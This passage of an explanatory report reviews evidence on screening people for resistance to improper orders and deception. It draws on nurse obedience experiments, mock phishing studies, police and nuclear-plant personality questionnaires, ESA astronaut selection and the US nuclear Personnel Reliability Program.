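| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | The name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which nobody had heard of | Valium, which they knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody on hand to ask | Free to consult others |
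| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

All three conditions changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, have made the nurses more willing to accept the order, so the likelier explanations are that they knew what too much Valium does and could check with somebody. An employer can provide both that knowledge and the chance to check without testing anyone's character.

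If the nurses in the two studies were alike, about 95 percent of such nurses would obey the first order and 11 percent the second, so at least 84 percent would obey the first and refuse the second. The samples were so small that the true figure could be as low as about 57 percent, and nurses may have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that the 16 nurses who refused in Rank and Jacobson's study had strong characters or that the 21 who obeyed in Hofling's had weak ones. In Hofling's study, there was also almost no variation in behavior for a personality test to predict, since all but one of the nurses obeyed.

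### Staged emergencies with a senior doctor

A test can only distinguish between people if some pass and others fail. *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) came closer to this. An actor playing a senior physician walked in on a simulated emergency with an infant and gave an incorrect order, which 24 of the 48 teams followed. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. However, the study tested teams, not individuals, and a member of a team that refused may have contributed nothing to the refusal.

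In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) tested 59 trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists individually. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. The doctor brushed off suggestions and said he was ultimately responsible for what happened. To pass, a student had to challenge him directly, for instance by telling him to stop, and 38 did. Many of the rest realised that the patient was in danger but only asked questions or repeatedly read out the oxygen level.

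A week earlier, the students had filled in a questionnaire that included a scale for respect for authority, but the statistical model that Violato and colleagues used to select predictors dropped that scale. Students who were more confident about managing a patient's airway were less likely to challenge the doctor. The full model classified 74 percent of students correctly, but guessing that everyone would challenge the doctor would be nearly as accurate, since 64 percent did.

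Adding one more character to the scene had a much clearer effect. For half of the students, another actor played the patient's distraught sister. The researchers expected her to distract the students and make them more obedient, but among the trainee respiratory therapists, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when she was there and only 6 of 20 when she was not. Perhaps her distress made the danger harder to ignore. An assessor who ran only one version would have formed an opinion of the class that depended heavily on which version they chose.

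Nurses' accounts of real orders also give little help in identifying a type of person who refuses. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order. Those who had obeyed and those who had refused did not differ significantly in demographics or in the circumstances they described. They did differ in whom they held responsible for any harm to the patient, and the difference fitted Milgram's idea that obedient people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. An employer could ask candidates about responsibility, but the nurses answered after the event, when those who had obeyed had a motive to blame the doctor.

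### Fake emails at a San Diego hospital

Staged orders take a lot of work, and the nurse studies are tiny. Mock phishing produces far more data. Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to trick people into giving away information or access. It is a form of social engineering, which relies on tricking people instead of breaking in by technical means. Many employers now send harmless imitations of phishing messages to their own staff and record who clicks.

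*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly mock phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health, which sent ten different messages to 19,789 employees. Each employee received one message a month and failed by clicking its link. The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training, shown on screen after a failure, or to a comparison group that saw only an error page.

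Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of message mattered far more. A fake notice about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

Other studies of training have had mixed results. Ho and colleagues describe two in which employees' failure rates fell over time, but neither had an untrained comparison group, so the later messages may have been easier to spot. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier randomised study of more than 14,000 company employees, found that people who saw a voluntary training page after clicking did slightly worse afterwards than people who did not see one. If training barely helps, employers have more reason to want a test that identifies the people who will click.

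One mock phishing message is not enough to judge whether someone will resist persuasion. At UC San Diego, 9.7 percent of staff had failed a test after the first month, and 56 percent had failed at least one after the eighth. About half of the people who passed the first test therefore failed a later one, and hundreds avoided seven messages before clicking on the eighth.

### Whether the same people keep failing

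Vetting can use these results only if some people are consistently easier to fool than others. The failures at UC San Diego can be compared with what would have happened if everyone had been equally easy to fool. Suppose that each employee received the eight most widely sent messages and had the average chance, p, of clicking on each. The chance of never failing is then the product of the chances of avoiding each message:

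(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₈) ≈ 0.34.

The same assumptions give the expected share of staff with two, three or more failures.

| Failed at least | Expected if all staff were alike | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 66% | 56% |
| Twice | 25% | 25.9% |
| Three times | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| Four times | 0.7% | 3.5% |

More people never failed than would be expected if all staff were equally likely to fail, and about five times as many as expected failed four times or more. Some staff were therefore more likely to fail than others, but most failures came from people who failed only once or twice. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of hospital employees who had failed at least five tests in two years. After intensive mandatory training, they still failed the next five tests more often than their colleagues did.

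*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct study of repeat clicking. It followed 19,341 university faculty and staff through 17 mock phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. This amounts to a correlation of about 0.11 between one test and the next.

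Of 1,000 such employees, about 125 would click on a given message. If the university barred all of them from sensitive work, it would lose 100 people who would have passed the next test. About 106 of the original 1,000 would click in the next test, including 81 who had passed the first.

A longer record would be more useful. If stable differences between people explain the whole correlation, ρ, between any two messages, a record of k messages correlates with the next click at

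ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.11, a person's record over ten messages would correlate about 0.25 with whether they click on a later one. Sending more messages cannot raise this correlation above √ρ, or about 0.33, because chance plays a large part in any single click. But the ten-message record would correlate about 0.74 with the person's long-run tendency to click. Repeated mock phishing can therefore measure that tendency fairly well, whereas the OSS could not show as much for its ratings of emotional stability.

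But clicking may make people more likely to click again, for instance because nothing bad happened. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Before they corrected for stable differences and each person's history, the gap was 11.6 points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. Their lower estimate supports this, since other causes would account for about 88 percent of the gap, but under the higher estimate, which comes from their preferred method, other causes would account for only about 39 percent.

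Lasting differences between people also need not reflect character. An accounts clerk has to open invoices from strangers all day, and would probably click less often after moving to another job. When the university tracked whether people opened the messages, it found that they had opened only 35 percent. Many people therefore "passed" without facing any persuasion, and someone who rarely opens email would build up an excellent record.

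A previous click raised the chance of another by about 11 percentage points when the two messages used the same cues, but by only about 4 when they used entirely different ones, such as urgency in one and curiosity in the other. The OSS similarly found that candidates who kept their secrets in the basement were hardly any more likely than others to keep them upstairs. An engineer's response to a fake parking fine is therefore weak evidence of whether they would fall for a false job offer.

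### Personality, age and expertise

If stable differences exist, a questionnaire might detect them before hiring. *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 human factors that research has linked to security failures, and 302 interactions between them. The length of the list is discouraging, because a strong predictor would have made most of it unnecessary. The paper cites a review by Tornblad and colleagues that considered 32 possible predictors of falling for phishing and found no single strong one. However, combinations of impulsiveness, trust, low awareness and habitual use of a platform tended to go with greater vulnerability.

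Findings on age and gender conflict. *Influence of Human Factors on Cyber Security within Healthcare Organisations* lists both among the long-term factors behind people's decisions, along with personality, expertise and culture. But a review of phishing training by Jampen and colleagues, which Desolda and colleagues also discuss, found partly contradictory results for age, gender and technical knowledge. Differences between the test messages may explain some of the conflict. A fake notice about retirement benefits and a fake parcel delivery could well catch different age groups, so a study using only one of them would find an age difference that a study using the other could not reproduce.

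Expertise may even increase the risk. Another review that Desolda and colleagues summarise found that people with advanced computer knowledge were more vulnerable to malicious software, either because they overestimated themselves and took more risks or because they encountered more threats. If they only encountered more threats, the finding isn't evidence of worse judgment. Comparing staff by seniority has the same problem, because a director receives different mail from a porter and attackers have more reason to study the director. Researchers would have to send people of different ranks equally convincing messages to separate individual susceptibility from the effects of the job.

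### Short tests and long campaigns

A mock phishing email takes a few seconds to read, and the sender usually knows only the recipient's address and employer. Even modest tailoring makes the email more effective. In *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022) ran three campaigns at an Italian hospital with over 6,000 healthcare staff and found that staff were much more likely to act on customised messages than on a general one.

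A real attacker can spend months on one person. In November 2026, Futurism reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own investigation of a late October theft described months of preparation, including sham job interviews. An interview is a good setting for persuasion because the target expects questions about their work, wants to impress, and has a reason to hide the conversation from their employer. Someone who deletes every suspicious email might still talk freely to a friendly recruiter in a third interview, much as OSS candidates did over a cigarette.

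Nobody has shown that resistance to a ten-second test predicts resistance to a three-month campaign. The tests also measure only whether people will take a small step. At the university, staff clicked on 12.5 percent of messages, but when a message led to a false login page, they entered their details only about 3 percent of the time. Copying a secret file for a stranger is a much bigger step than either. Clicking is a reasonable criterion for an employer worried about stolen passwords, because an attacker needs only one success. Even the weakest message at UC San Diego, sent to 100 people, would have an 84 percent chance of fooling at least one. But clicking is a poor criterion for whether a launch officer or an engineer would knowingly do something harmful after weeks of flattery.

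An employer could stage a longer approach by paying someone to befriend an operator over several months. That would resemble the real threat more closely, but it would be expensive, only a few operators could be tested this way, and the deception would be much more serious than a fake parking fine.

### What testing does to trust

Even short tests can harm the people tested. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing simulations increased employees' stress, lowered their confidence in their own ability and tired them with too many warnings. Volunteers interviewed in other studies liked the exercises and said the tests kept them alert, though people who resent a test may be less willing to be interviewed about it. The nurses in Hofling's experiment had not agreed to take part, and some were distressed to learn what they had been ready to do.

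Employers can tell staff in advance that tests will happen without saying when. UC San Diego Health did so, and 56 percent of staff still failed at least once, so a general warning need not ruin the test. The warning also gives staff less reason to feel tricked and lets them object before anyone deceives them.

The hospital had also promised that the results would not affect anyone's employment. An employer who used the results for vetting could not make that promise. Staff would then have a motive to warn one another about tests and to keep quiet after clicking on a real malicious link, when the security team most needs to hear from them. Consequences might still improve behaviour. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a 2024 study that Ho and colleagues describe, training worked no better than sending people a warning about the consequences of failing again. But an employer would have to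 weigh that benefit against the reports it might lose.

Frequent tests could also teach people to refuse too much. A nurse who suspects that every urgent call is a test may delay a dose that a patient needs, and an operator may ignore a genuine order to shut down a plant. A fair test would therefore include valid but unusual orders and count refusing them as a failure. The nurse experiments and the phishing campaigns used only requests that staff should have turned down, so a person who rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

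## Personality questionnaires for nuclear plant staff and police

US rules on who may work in a nuclear power plant require the plant to look into applicants' pasts, give them a psychological questionnaire, and train their colleagues to watch them. The rules do not call for tests with staged orders or mock phishing. The best evidence on such questionnaires comes from police departments, where researchers have compared officers' pre-hiring scores with later complaints, dismissals and supervisors' ratings.

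### Getting unescorted access to a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors in the United States. Its access rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers everyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort and anyone who could affect the plant's safety electronically, even remotely. The rule's stated aim is "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy and reliable (current text in eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*).

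The plant verifies the applicant's identity, questions employers from the previous three years, reviews credit and criminal records, and speaks to references outside the family. The NRC also lists drug and alcohol screening among the steps.

A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist then conducts a psychological assessment, which must include a standardised questionnaire designed to detect signs of mental disorder or disturbed personality. The psychologist sets a threshold for each scale in advance, and anyone whose scores suggest a problem must have a clinical interview. People in critical jobs must have the interview whatever they score, and must repeat the psychological assessment within five years. These jobs include reactor operators, armed guards, staff who search for weapons, administrators of the plant's computer networks, and managers who decide on access. Other staff repeat the assessment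 only if they have been without access for more than a year.

Everyone with access must also watch the others for behaviour that could endanger the plant. They pass an examination on recognising such behaviour before they start, and take refresher training about once a year. They must report any concerns, and an official who finds reason to doubt a person's reliability must suspend or end that person's access while investigating. Supervisors review each member of staff annually and interview those they see too rarely to judge.

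Colleagues may well notice drinking, distress or a sudden interest in a part of the plant unrelated to someone's job. They would find it much harder to spot a person who will obey an improper order, because that person behaves normally until the order comes. The psychologist could ask about pressure in the interview, but the rule does not require it.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed changes to the access rule. Supervisors who see an employee often would no longer have to review that employee annually, and plants would stop rechecking credit histories, which the NRC considers of little value after the first check.

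The proposal would remove the psychological assessment only at plants that can show they have no "achievable target sets", which are roughly combinations of equipment that an attacker could disable to cause a serious release of radiation. A plant would have to show this without counting on guards or operators to step in. Those plants could also replace the full training in observing colleagues with brief guidance on what to report. The exemption makes sense in principle, because vetting matters less where one person can do less harm. eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already sets out an alternative programme for some new reactors licensed under separate rules.

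Ordinary plants must still use the psychological assessment, and the proposal would keep that requirement. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final security rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC completed under Executive Order 14300 concerned the licensing of reactor designs.

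The NRC is also changing how it inspects plants. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), it is retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty. Baseline security inspections would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Fewer inspection hours could make it harder to tell how carefully plants carry out the vetting that remains.

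### How a clinical questionnaire works

The access rule does not name a questionnaire, but the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which Elms gave to Milgram's volunteers, fits its description. A recent version, the MMPI-2-RF, has 338 true-or-false statements and 51 scales. Each scale counts a person's answers to a group of related statements, for example about anxiety or cynicism. The scorer then compares that count, x, with those of a sample of the general population, whose mean is m and standard deviation s. Leaving aside some refinements, the result is a T score:

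T = 50 + 10(x − m)/s.

An average person scores 50. The usual cut-off for a high score is 65, which is one and a half standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of the population will exceed 65 on any one scale. The questionnaire has 40 scales for personality and symptoms, and if they were all independent, 94 percent of ordinary people would exceed 65 on at least one. The scales overlap a good deal, so the real share is lower, but a plant that rejected everyone with any high score would still turn away many sound people. Interviewing people who score high is much more reasonable.

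Nine other scales check how the person answered the questions. Some detect careless answering or invented symptoms, and two detect people presenting themselves too favorably. Uncommon Virtues counts claims to moral qualities that few people have, and Adjustment Validity counts claims to be unusually well adjusted. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* describes the first as a measure of impression management and the second as a measure of self-deception. A study of medical and psychiatric patients, *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance*, treated a score of 80 on the first or 70 on the second as definite under-reporting of problems.

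These scales cannot separate a calm, upright person from someone pretending to be one, since both would give the same answers. Job applicants' scores also differ greatly from those of the general population. In a sample report in Pearson's *MMPI-2-RF Police Candidate Interpretive Report*, "Mr. C" scored 38 on Adjustment Validity. If scores follow a bell curve, about 12 percent of the general population would score that low, but only 0.7 percent of 2,074 police candidates did. A psychologist who sets thresholds for a nuclear plant therefore has to choose whom to compare applicants with, because a score that is ordinary in one group can be rare in another.

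### Police officers followed after hiring

*Predicting Postprobationary Job Performance of Police Officers Using CPI and MMPI–2–RF* (Roberts, Tarescavage and colleagues, 2018) is a study of 143 male officers in a large department on the US West Coast. Before joining, the officers had taken the MMPI and the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), a questionnaire about normal personality. In 1991, when most had served for several years, trained supervisors rated their work and any signs of misconduct. The table gives some of the stronger correlations between scores and later problems, with and without a correction for range restriction.

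| Scale | Problem | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness (MMPI) | Poor relations with citizens | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Interpersonal Passivity (MMPI) | Poor relations with citizens | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| Juvenile Conduct Problems (MMPI) | Dishonesty | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Socialization (CPI) | Dishonesty | −0.24 | −0.42 |
| Integrity (CPI) | Poor relations with citizens | −0.25 | −0.32 |
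| Leadership Potential (CPI) | Excessive force | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The Socialization scale measures how far a person accepts social rules. Supervisors saw signs of dishonesty in 4 of the 13 officers who scored 50 or lower, compared with 5 of the other 129. The relative risk was 7.9, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 26. Rejecting all 13 would have kept out 4 of the 9 officers who seemed dishonest, along with 9 about whom supervisors had no such complaint. Some employers would accept that trade for a job in which one dishonest person could do enormous damage.

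Roberts and colleagues compared dozens of scales with many kinds of problem, and some will have matched by luck, so the correlations for the scales in the table are probably too high. Three of the four researchers earn royalties from one of the questionnaires, and the fourth has received grants from the MMPI's publisher. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the work on new officers before anyone relies on a particular scale.

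The ratings were also unreliable, because supervisors often disagreed about the same officer. For most problems, their agreement was only somewhere above 0.20. At 0.20, even a perfect test could correlate at most √0.20, or about 0.45, with one supervisor's ratings. Agreement was close to zero for theft, illegal drug use and unethical behaviour, which are among the problems a nuclear plant would most want to predict, so Roberts and colleagues left them out.

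Complaints and dismissals depend less on one supervisor's opinion than supervisor ratings do. Roberts and colleagues describe a study by Sellbom, Fischler and Ben-Porath (2007), which followed 291 male officers. Scores on the MMPI's main clinical scales correlated between 0.15 and 0.29 with outcomes such as citizen complaints, internal investigations and forced departures. Officers with high Cynicism scores were three times as likely as others to receive citizen complaints, but the correlation was only 0.15, and a test with a high relative risk can still be a poor predictor for most individuals.

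Cut-offs designed for patients are of limited use in screening applicants because those who get hired report so few problems. *MMPI-2-RF Predictors of Police Officer Problem Behavior*, a study in *Assessment*, followed 136 male officers through probation and found a significantly higher risk of problems among those who scored above cut-offs of 45 and 50, which are average or better in the general population. Tarescavage, Brewster and colleagues (2015) found similarly low and closely bunched scores when they compared 131 male officers' answers before hiring with later ratings of their performance.

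### Why the standard validity figures fell

The corrected correlations in the police table need particular caution. Roberts and colleagues estimated how well the scales would predict if officers' scores were as spread out as those of the general public. But a department chooses among applicants, and many unsuitable people never apply. The correction also produced an impossible correlation of 1.24 between the Gastrointestinal Complaints scale and abuse of sick leave.

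A similar overcorrection had affected the figures that employers quote for most selection methods. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined those figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The earlier figures below come from a widely cited 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. An integrity test assesses honesty, either directly, with questions on attitudes to theft for example, or through related traits. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale.

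| Method | Earlier validity | Revised validity | Candidates in the top half who would also be in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 in 100 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60 in 100 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | 56 in 100 |

In most studies, the researchers tested existing employees whom the employer had chosen without using the test, so their scores were nearly as spread out as those of applicants. Range restriction can be severe when an employer hires people based on the test itself, but the earlier reviews had assumed it was severe in nearly every study.

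Suppose that a company hires the top fifth of applicants on an interview, and that interview scores correlate 0.3 with a personality test. The spread of personality scores among those hired is then about 96 percent of the spread among applicants. Reversing the earlier formula for range restriction gives

r = r′ / √(u² + r′²(1 − u²)),

where r′ is the correlation among employees and u is the ratio of the two spreads. If r′ is 0.30, using the right value of 0.96 for u gives about 0.31. A reviewer who borrowed a value of two-thirds from studies of stricter selection would report 0.43. Sackett and colleagues argued that reviewers should not make the correction unless they have good evidence of how much restriction occurred.

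Of the three, the structured interview predicts job performance best and is the easiest to adapt. An interviewer could ask each candidate to describe a time when a manager wanted them to break a rule, and score what the candidate did. But the figure of 0.42 is for job performance in general, and applicants can prepare a flattering answer to that question too.

### Good ratings and resistance to pressure

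None of the police studies described here measured resistance to pressure or persuasion. They recorded whether officers wrote clearly, drove safely, used too much force, drew complaints or lost their jobs. Some complaints may have involved an officer who gave way to a colleague or took a bribe, but the researchers did not separate those from complaints about officers who misbehaved without encouragement.

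Resistance could even count as a fault under these criteria. An officer who refuses a sergeant's improper order may get a poor rating from that sergeant for reliability or relations with coworkers, while an officer who obeys may get a good one. Dismissals have the same weakness as a criterion when the person who gave the order also decides whom to dismiss.

People who score high on the Interpersonal Passivity scale tend to be unassertive and to let others take charge. In the study by Roberts and colleagues, supervisors reported fewer problems with passive officers in seven areas, including reliability and relations with coworkers. Officers with very low passivity scores were nearly seven times as likely as others to have trouble controlling conflict. A department that used these findings would favour less assertive applicants. They may well be more pleasant to deal with and less likely to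 start fights, but they could plausibly also find it harder to refuse a superior.

Elms compared Milgram's obedient and defiant volunteers and found no significant difference on the MMPI's standard scales. The sample was small, but the comparison is more relevant to resistance than a correlation with supervisors' ratings, because Elms knew what each volunteer had done when an authority told him to continue.

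### Faking

Applicants have a reason to describe themselves as calmer and more dutiful than they are. The officers Roberts and colleagues studied had scored above the general population by 8 points on Uncommon Virtues, 14 on Adjustment Validity, and 19, or almost two standard deviations, on the CPI's Good Impression scale. Some of the gap may be genuine, since the department had tried to hire well-adjusted people. In a 2006 review by Birkeland and colleagues, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on both conscientiousness and emotional stability.

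Defenders of the tests say faking does little harm to validity. If everyone adds the same amount to their score, the ranking stays the same. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) found that adjusting scores for socially desirable answering did not make them better predictors of job performance. In Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), more than 5,000 rejected applicants retook the same personality test six months later, and only about 5 percent had improved on any given scale. The police results also support the defenders, because those officers answered as real applicants, so the observed correlations already include any damage from faking.

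Critics reply that some people exaggerate more than others, and that employers hire from the top of the list, where exaggerators are overrepresented. They also object that scales for socially desirable answering partly measure real virtues, so adjusting for them is a poor test of whether faking matters. The rejected applicants were trying to get a job both times, so they may have exaggerated both times.

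Both sides can be right, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a trait correlates 0.30 with performance, that half of all applicants raise their score by one standard deviation, and that the other half answer honestly. The average rise is then 0.5, close to what Birkeland and colleagues found. If exaggerating has nothing to do with the trait or with performance, the correlation falls only to

0.30 / √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.27.

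If the employer hires the top fifth of scorers, about 82 percent of those hired will have exaggerated their answers. The people hired would still average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, compared with 1.40 if everyone had been honest. This is a small loss for an ordinary employer, but a bigger problem for one that screens for honesty, because most of the people it selects were not fully truthful on the test.

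People who fake their answers may or may not also be easier to pressure. Someone who works out what an employer wants to hear and says it might do the same for a corrupt superior. But the OSS wanted recruits who could keep up a false story under questioning, and a talent for faking may have helped them.

A strict limit on Adjustment Validity scores would remove many good candidates along with the fakers, because the hired police officers averaged about 64 on that scale, only 6 points below the level for definite under-reporting. Later applicants would also learn to admit to a few harmless faults to stay under the limit.

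### The European Space Agency's 902 candidates

Even honest answers may not help much when nearly all the applicants are impressive. *Psychometric Personality Differences Between Candidates in Astronaut Selection* (Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues, 2016) describes how the European Space Agency (ESA) tested 902 aspiring astronauts in 2008 and 2009. They first took tests of abilities such as memory, attention, mental arithmetic and English, and had to reach a minimum score in every one. They also filled in two personality questionnaires, which did not directly decide who went through. The 192 who passed went on to group exercises and interviews, after which a board recommended 46 for medical examination.

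The table gives average scores on the Big Five traits. Within each group, individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 13 to 16 points.

| Trait | Failed ability tests (710) | Failed exercises or interviews (146) | Recommended (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 49.8 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Extraversion | 126.9 | 126.1 | 130.9 |
| Openness | 128.7 | 130.1 | 130.6 |
| Agreeableness | 132.9 | 134.5 | 138.1 |
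| Conscientiousness | 141.0 | 140.0 | 142.2 |

Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood, separated the groups best. If scores follow bell curves, there is about a 65 percent chance that a randomly chosen recommended candidate would be less neurotic than a randomly chosen candidate who failed the ability tests. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50 percent. Against a candidate who failed at the second stage, it is about 57 percent, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. For conscientiousness, which many employers value, the figure is about 54 percent.

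The board also gave each of the 192 finalists a mark from 1 to 9 for overall suitability, and none of the Big Five traits correlated significantly with it. German researchers had designed the second questionnaire for aerospace jobs. Two of its scales correlated with the mark: Achievement at 0.19 and Vitality, which measures physical robustness and athletic ambition, at 0.18. Neither correlation would be significant after a strict correction for testing all eleven of the questionnaire's scales.

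Mittelstädt and colleagues sensibly suggest that the differences were so small because very anxious people seldom apply to live in a space station, and ESA's entry requirements had already removed many people without strong academic or professional records. An earlier NASA study had also found that the same Big Five questionnaire did not separate successful from unsuccessful finalists. NASA was then mainly trying to exclude people with psychological disorders, whereas ESA was looking for positive qualities but found only slightly larger differences.

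The result for neuroticism may reflect how candidates perform under pressure. ESA recruits astronauts so rarely that most candidates would have only one chance in their lives, and Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest that anxiety may have lowered some people's test scores. But failing at mental arithmetic because of nerves is different from giving in to a threat. The recommended candidates were also somewhat more agreeable than the rest, which should help a crew get along for months in a confined space, but in the French version of Milgram's experiment, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks.

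All these comparisons are based on how candidates impressed ESA's assessors rather than how well they later did in orbit. ESA sends too few people into space for a reliable analysis of their performance, so Mittelstädt and colleagues recommend testing the questionnaires in simulated missions.

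## The US programme for certifying people who handle nuclear weapons

The US armed forces certify people who handle nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s. A commander reviews each person's records before certifying them and then keeps watching them. The program does not require a personality questionnaire, although the NRC requires one from people who work in power reactors. The program's published figures show how many people commanders removed and why, but almost nothing about how certified people respond to an improper order or a clever deception.

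### Which jobs need certification

The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). They cover people with access to nuclear weapons, to the codes and messages that control their use, or to enough nuclear material to be worth stealing.

People in "critical" positions control the codes, could help to launch a weapon, or know enough to tamper with one undetected. They include missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders. People in "controlled" positions either guard weapons or have access to them without that knowledge, like the crane operators who move them. Clerks and cooks at the same bases need no certification, and neither do visitors watched by a certified person who could recognise an unauthorised act.

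The number of certified people fell from nearly 120,000 in 1975 to 10,603 at the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Part of the drop came from reclassifying Air Force guards, who moved in 2016 to a separate set of rules about who may carry a gun. Those rules covered another 36,464 people, many of them at bases without nuclear weapons.

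### How a commander certifies someone

The certifying official is usually the unit's commander and must have enough personal contact with subordinates to judge them continually. A more senior reviewing official oversees the process.

The official first checks the candidate's security investigation. Critical positions require eligibility for Top Secret information and controlled positions require Secret, normally based on an investigation completed in the past five years. A specially trained clinician screens the candidate's health records and tells the official about anything that might affect reliability. If the records are inadequate, the clinician examines the candidate and arranges a mental health consultation if one seems necessary. Many candidates can therefore qualify without meeting a psychologist. The official also reads the personnel file and must interview the candidate in person.

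Candidates take drug tests as well. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires certified military staff to take one every calendar year. Some people who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests.

The official then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". Candidates should be dependable, alert, emotionally stable, loyal and able to work in an emergency, with a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Only a few things lead to automatic rejection, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the official's own loss of confidence in the person.

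Giving this decision to the commander makes sense because the commander sees the person at work, but the commander also has to fill the unit's posts. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), the physician Herbert Abrams describes an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site who for three months ignored a subordinate's request for drug testing. The commander knew that replacements for certified soldiers were unlikely to come, and acted only after police had arrested some of the soldiers for possession.

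### Suspension and decertification

Certified people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. In *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014), an Air Force colonel who helped to run the programme gives the example of a pending divorce, which most officers could keep to themselves. Supervisors, clinicians and personnel offices also pass information to the certifying official. For reservists and others the official seldom sees, extra interviews, credit checks or calls to a civilian employer can provide some of the missing information.

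An official who has doubts about someone can suspend or decertify them. Suspension takes the person off nuclear duties without starting a process to remove them permanently. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. It suits someone who is on strong medication or whose parent has just died. When officials suspect suicidal behaviour, they must suspend the person until a mental health assessment is complete.

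Decertification means the person no longer meets the standards. The certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, the reviewing official must approve the decision, and the decision stays on the person's permanent record. Only the head of the military department or agency, or someone acting with that authority, can approve reinstatement. A person's rights to contest the decision depend on their service. According to the trade site ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy accept a written rebuttal and the Navy allows an appeal, while the Air Force allows only a request for reconsideration.

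A mild option is sensible because few people would admit to a drinking problem or a bad month if doing so always ended their careers.

### No test of resistance

The Department of Defense does not require candidates to be tested with a staged order, a mock approach by a stranger or an interview under stress. The criterion closest to resistance is the ability to work "in adverse or emergency situations", but the manual gives no method for assessing it. Otherwise the department treats pressure mainly as leverage that others could use against a candidate, as the rules for security clearances do.

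The Army has taught its personnel that human behaviour is too unpredictable for any positive test of reliability, so officials may presume that a person is reliable when there is no evidence to the contrary. Because they have no such test, they screen people beforehand and keep evaluating them.

The Army is probably right that no test could certify someone as reliable, since the OSS interviews and the police questionnaires predicted later conduct only weakly. But presuming that someone is reliable works only as well as the search for evidence to the contrary, and a tendency to give in to pressure may not leave any evidence.

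Other countries have screened nuclear personnel differently. Abrams (1991) surveyed the nuclear powers in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* and reported that France gave its personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain used only the screening it required for all its forces. Abrams wanted the United States to add standardised psychological tests, an interview to assess emotional stability, and a physician's examination for every candidate. The current US manual still requires none of these for everyone. They might help officials spot illness and misconduct, but nobody has shown that they would identify people who resist pressure.

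### Who loses certification

Defense Department figures that Abrams collected cover every year from 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
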